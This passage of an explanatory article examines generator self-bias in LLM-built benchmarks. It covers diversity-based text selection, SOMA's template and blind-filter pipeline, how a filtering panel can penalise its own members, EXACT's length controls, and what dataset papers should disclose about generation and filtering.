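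Weighting adds little when there are few generators. With three, it lowered self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030, because there was too little information to estimate the weights well. It also gives more weight to generators that agree with each other, which could be a problem if many of them are related. Of the seven in this study, two are Qwen models and a third is built on a Qwen model. A builder who wants to dilute bias should probably choose generators from different families before considering how to weight them.

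A benchmark with near-zero self-bias can still give different results from a human-written one. In language understanding, a correlation of 0.834 with human-benchmark scores leaves about 30% of the variation in those scores unexplained. SILENCER also uses about 30% more tokens (the word fragments that model providers charge for), a small added cost when items cost around a cent or less.

### Selecting the most varied texts

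A benchmark builder with only one model to generate texts can generate more than necessary and keep the most varied. Xu and colleagues generated 200 texts per language. A program measured each text's similarity to the model's other texts by the character sequences they shared, then averaged the five highest similarities. They kept the 50 texts with the lowest averages as the varied set. For comparison, they also took the 50 most similar texts and a random 50.

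The table shows self-bias in ranks, averaged over translation from Bemba and Aymara into English. A negative number means that the model ranked better on its own texts.

| Grader | Texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent metric | Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Independent metric | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Independent metric | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
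| Model itself | Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Model itself | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Model itself | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

With the independent metric, the varied texts produced significantly less self-bias than the most similar ones for all three models. Xu and colleagues call the effect more modest for Claude, but in their figures Claude's self-bias changes the most.

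For a benchmark builder, the more realistic alternative is random selection, and selecting varied texts has a smaller benefit over that, about a fifth for Gemini and GPT-4.1 with the independent metric. More varied texts cannot correct a biased grader. When the models graded themselves, selection helped Gemini but made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 or Claude.

This kind of selection still only filters the generator's output, so it cannot add subjects the generator never covered. Having another model paraphrase the texts might remove more of the generator's characteristic patterns, but Xu and colleagues warn that it could introduce patterns from the second model.

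### Templates and human review in SOMA

Some builders try to prevent the bias by giving the generator fewer choices. *SOMA*, the October 2026 benchmark of body movement in first-person video, starts from two video collections that already have timed descriptions of what the camera wearer does. Gemini 2.5 Flash selects a stretch of these descriptions and turns it into a multiple-choice question using a fixed pattern.

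In one example from its instructions, a person opens a refrigerator three times. They take out a bottle of milk after the first time, put it back after the second, and walk to the living room after the third. The pattern turns this into a question about what the person does right after first opening the refrigerator. The correct answer is that they take out the milk, and at least two of the wrong answers must be things they did after the other openings. This leaves the generator little room to invent an answer or to write wrong options that are easy to spot.

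The language model still picks the stretch of video and words the question and options. The pattern for this task also doesn't specify where the third wrong answer comes from.

The pipeline produced 3,928 questions. Four models tried to answer each one without the video, and the builders removed the 1,801 questions (45.9%) that at least two models got right. A person reviewed the other 2,127 against the video, accepting 945, changing 586 and deleting 596. The builders added 101 handwritten questions about counting repeated movements, because the descriptions were unreliable for counts. The final benchmark has 1,632 questions.

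The blind test removes questions that a model can answer from general knowledge or from clues in the wording, but it also removes many good questions by chance. If four models guess at random among four options, at least two will be right about 26% of the time.

### How a filter can penalise the generator

Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the four blind solvers, which *SOMA* presents as a protection against generator bias. Including it removes questions that Gemini can guess, but this may overcorrect and put Gemini at a disadvantage.

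*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) explains why a model's own vote can never raise its score when the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. Gemini's answer determines whether a question stays only when exactly one of the other three solvers gets it right. The filter then removes the question if Gemini also gets it right and keeps it if Gemini gets it wrong, so the only such questions left are ones Gemini failed.

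The effect can be large. Suppose each of the four solvers guesses 40% of the questions correctly, independently of the others. Gemini would then have guessed only 18% of the surviving questions correctly, while an outside model that also guesses 40% correctly, independently of the solvers, would still guess 40% of them correctly. The difference would be smaller in practice because real models find many of the same questions easy to guess.

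Li measured the penalty by forming random panels from stored model answers. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a panel member lost 4.07 points when the panel had eight models and 0.39 when it had 96. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

Unlike in these cases, the solvers in *SOMA* voted without the video, but the final scores come from answers given with it. Li's proof does not cover votes and scores based on different answers from the same model, so the direction of the effect is an open question. It probably depends on how often Gemini repeats its original guess when it can't make out the video. In Li's closest experiment, models voted with their answers to one version of the BigCodeBench prompts and were scored on their answers to another. With eight models, they still lost 1.24 points, about a third of the usual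 penalty.

A filter can also affect models that are related to those on the voting panel. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, non-voting models from that family lost about 0.66 points. An older paper, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), similarly warned that filtering against one model can be unfair to models with the same base.

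Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 34.8% on *SOMA*. Guessing gives 25%, the best model scored 50.0%, and people averaged 68.5%. Flash's low score looks like the expected penalty but doesn't prove there is one. Flash is older and smaller than many of its competitors, and may just be bad at the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family, scored 46.9%.

Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 36.6% on the 101 hand-written counting questions, which neither the generator nor the blind filter affected, while Opus led by 10 points on the benchmark as a whole. This is only weak evidence of a penalty against Flash, because counting is a different skill and 101 questions are too few to rule out chance. A better test would score both models, with the video, on a random sample of the questions from before the blind filter.

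To avoid the problem, a builder can use blind solvers that will not appear in the ranking. Larger and more varied panels also help, although a panel of outside models could still penalise models related to its members.

### Length limits and text-only tests in EXACT

A generator commonly leaves clues in the wrong options, because it often writes them to go with a correct answer from another source. *EXACT* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 3,521 questions about skilled activities such as basketball, cooking and playing the violin. Each question has a video clip and five comments on the performance. The correct comment comes from a human coach, and GPT-4o invented the other four.

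If the correct comment were usually the longest, a model could pick it without watching the clip. Yi and colleagues therefore required every wrong comment to be 80 to 120% as long as the correct one, with a length difference of at most eight words. They also had GPT-4o clean up the coaches' remarks, mainly by removing transcription errors and repetition, before it wrote the wrong comments. This probably made the correct comment harder to recognise by its style, but it also put GPT-4o's wording into all five options.

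Yi and colleagues then showed several models the five comments without the video and removed any question that more than 20% of the models answered correctly. Experts in each activity answered the remaining questions with the video before seeing the answer key. They rejected a question if the clip did not support the answer, another option was also true, or the wording was faulty.

GPT-4o came first in the final results with 44.7%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro with 43.9%. The difference is well within the margin of error, and without questions from another generator there is no way to tell whether GPT-4o benefited from having written the options.

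A text-only test could provide some evidence of bias if builders used it to compare models as well as to remove questions. If the generator answers correctly much more often than equally capable models without the video, its own wording is probably giving it clues. Builders would have to make this comparison before removing any questions, since the filter changes the result.

### What a dataset paper should disclose

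Readers need to know what the generator did before they can judge generator bias, and they need results for individual items to measure it. The following information would be enough in most cases.

| Information | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| The exact model used for each job, including writing, answering, screening and grading | Which tested models may have an advantage or a penalty |
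| The prompts, the templates and the source of the answer key | How much the generator could decide |
| The author of each item | Whether models do better on items from their own family |
| Each tested model's answer to each item | Paired comparisons and their margins |
| The rejected items and the reasons for rejection | Whether filtering changed the mix of subjects or the difficulty |
| For a model-based filter, the panel members, their families, the rule and the treatment of ties | Whose scores the filter may have lowered |
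| Scores on a human-written comparison set, with details of how people wrote and filtered it | Whether the estimate of self-bias is fair |

Li also recommends reporting results for models used in a filter, and for related models, separately from the others. It would make sense to do the same for models that generated the benchmark and models related to them.

Current papers cover parts of this list. Chen and Liu state where they used language models as test subjects, item authors and writing assistants. *SOMA* gives the number of questions removed at each stage and includes examples of its prompts.

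*RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand research papers, reports that DeepSeek revised 52% of its questions, GLM 29% and people 19%, while people revised 66% of the answers. A model's wording of the questions is therefore more likely to matter than its mistakes in the answer key. Readers would also need to know which questions DeepSeek reworded to check whether it does better on them.
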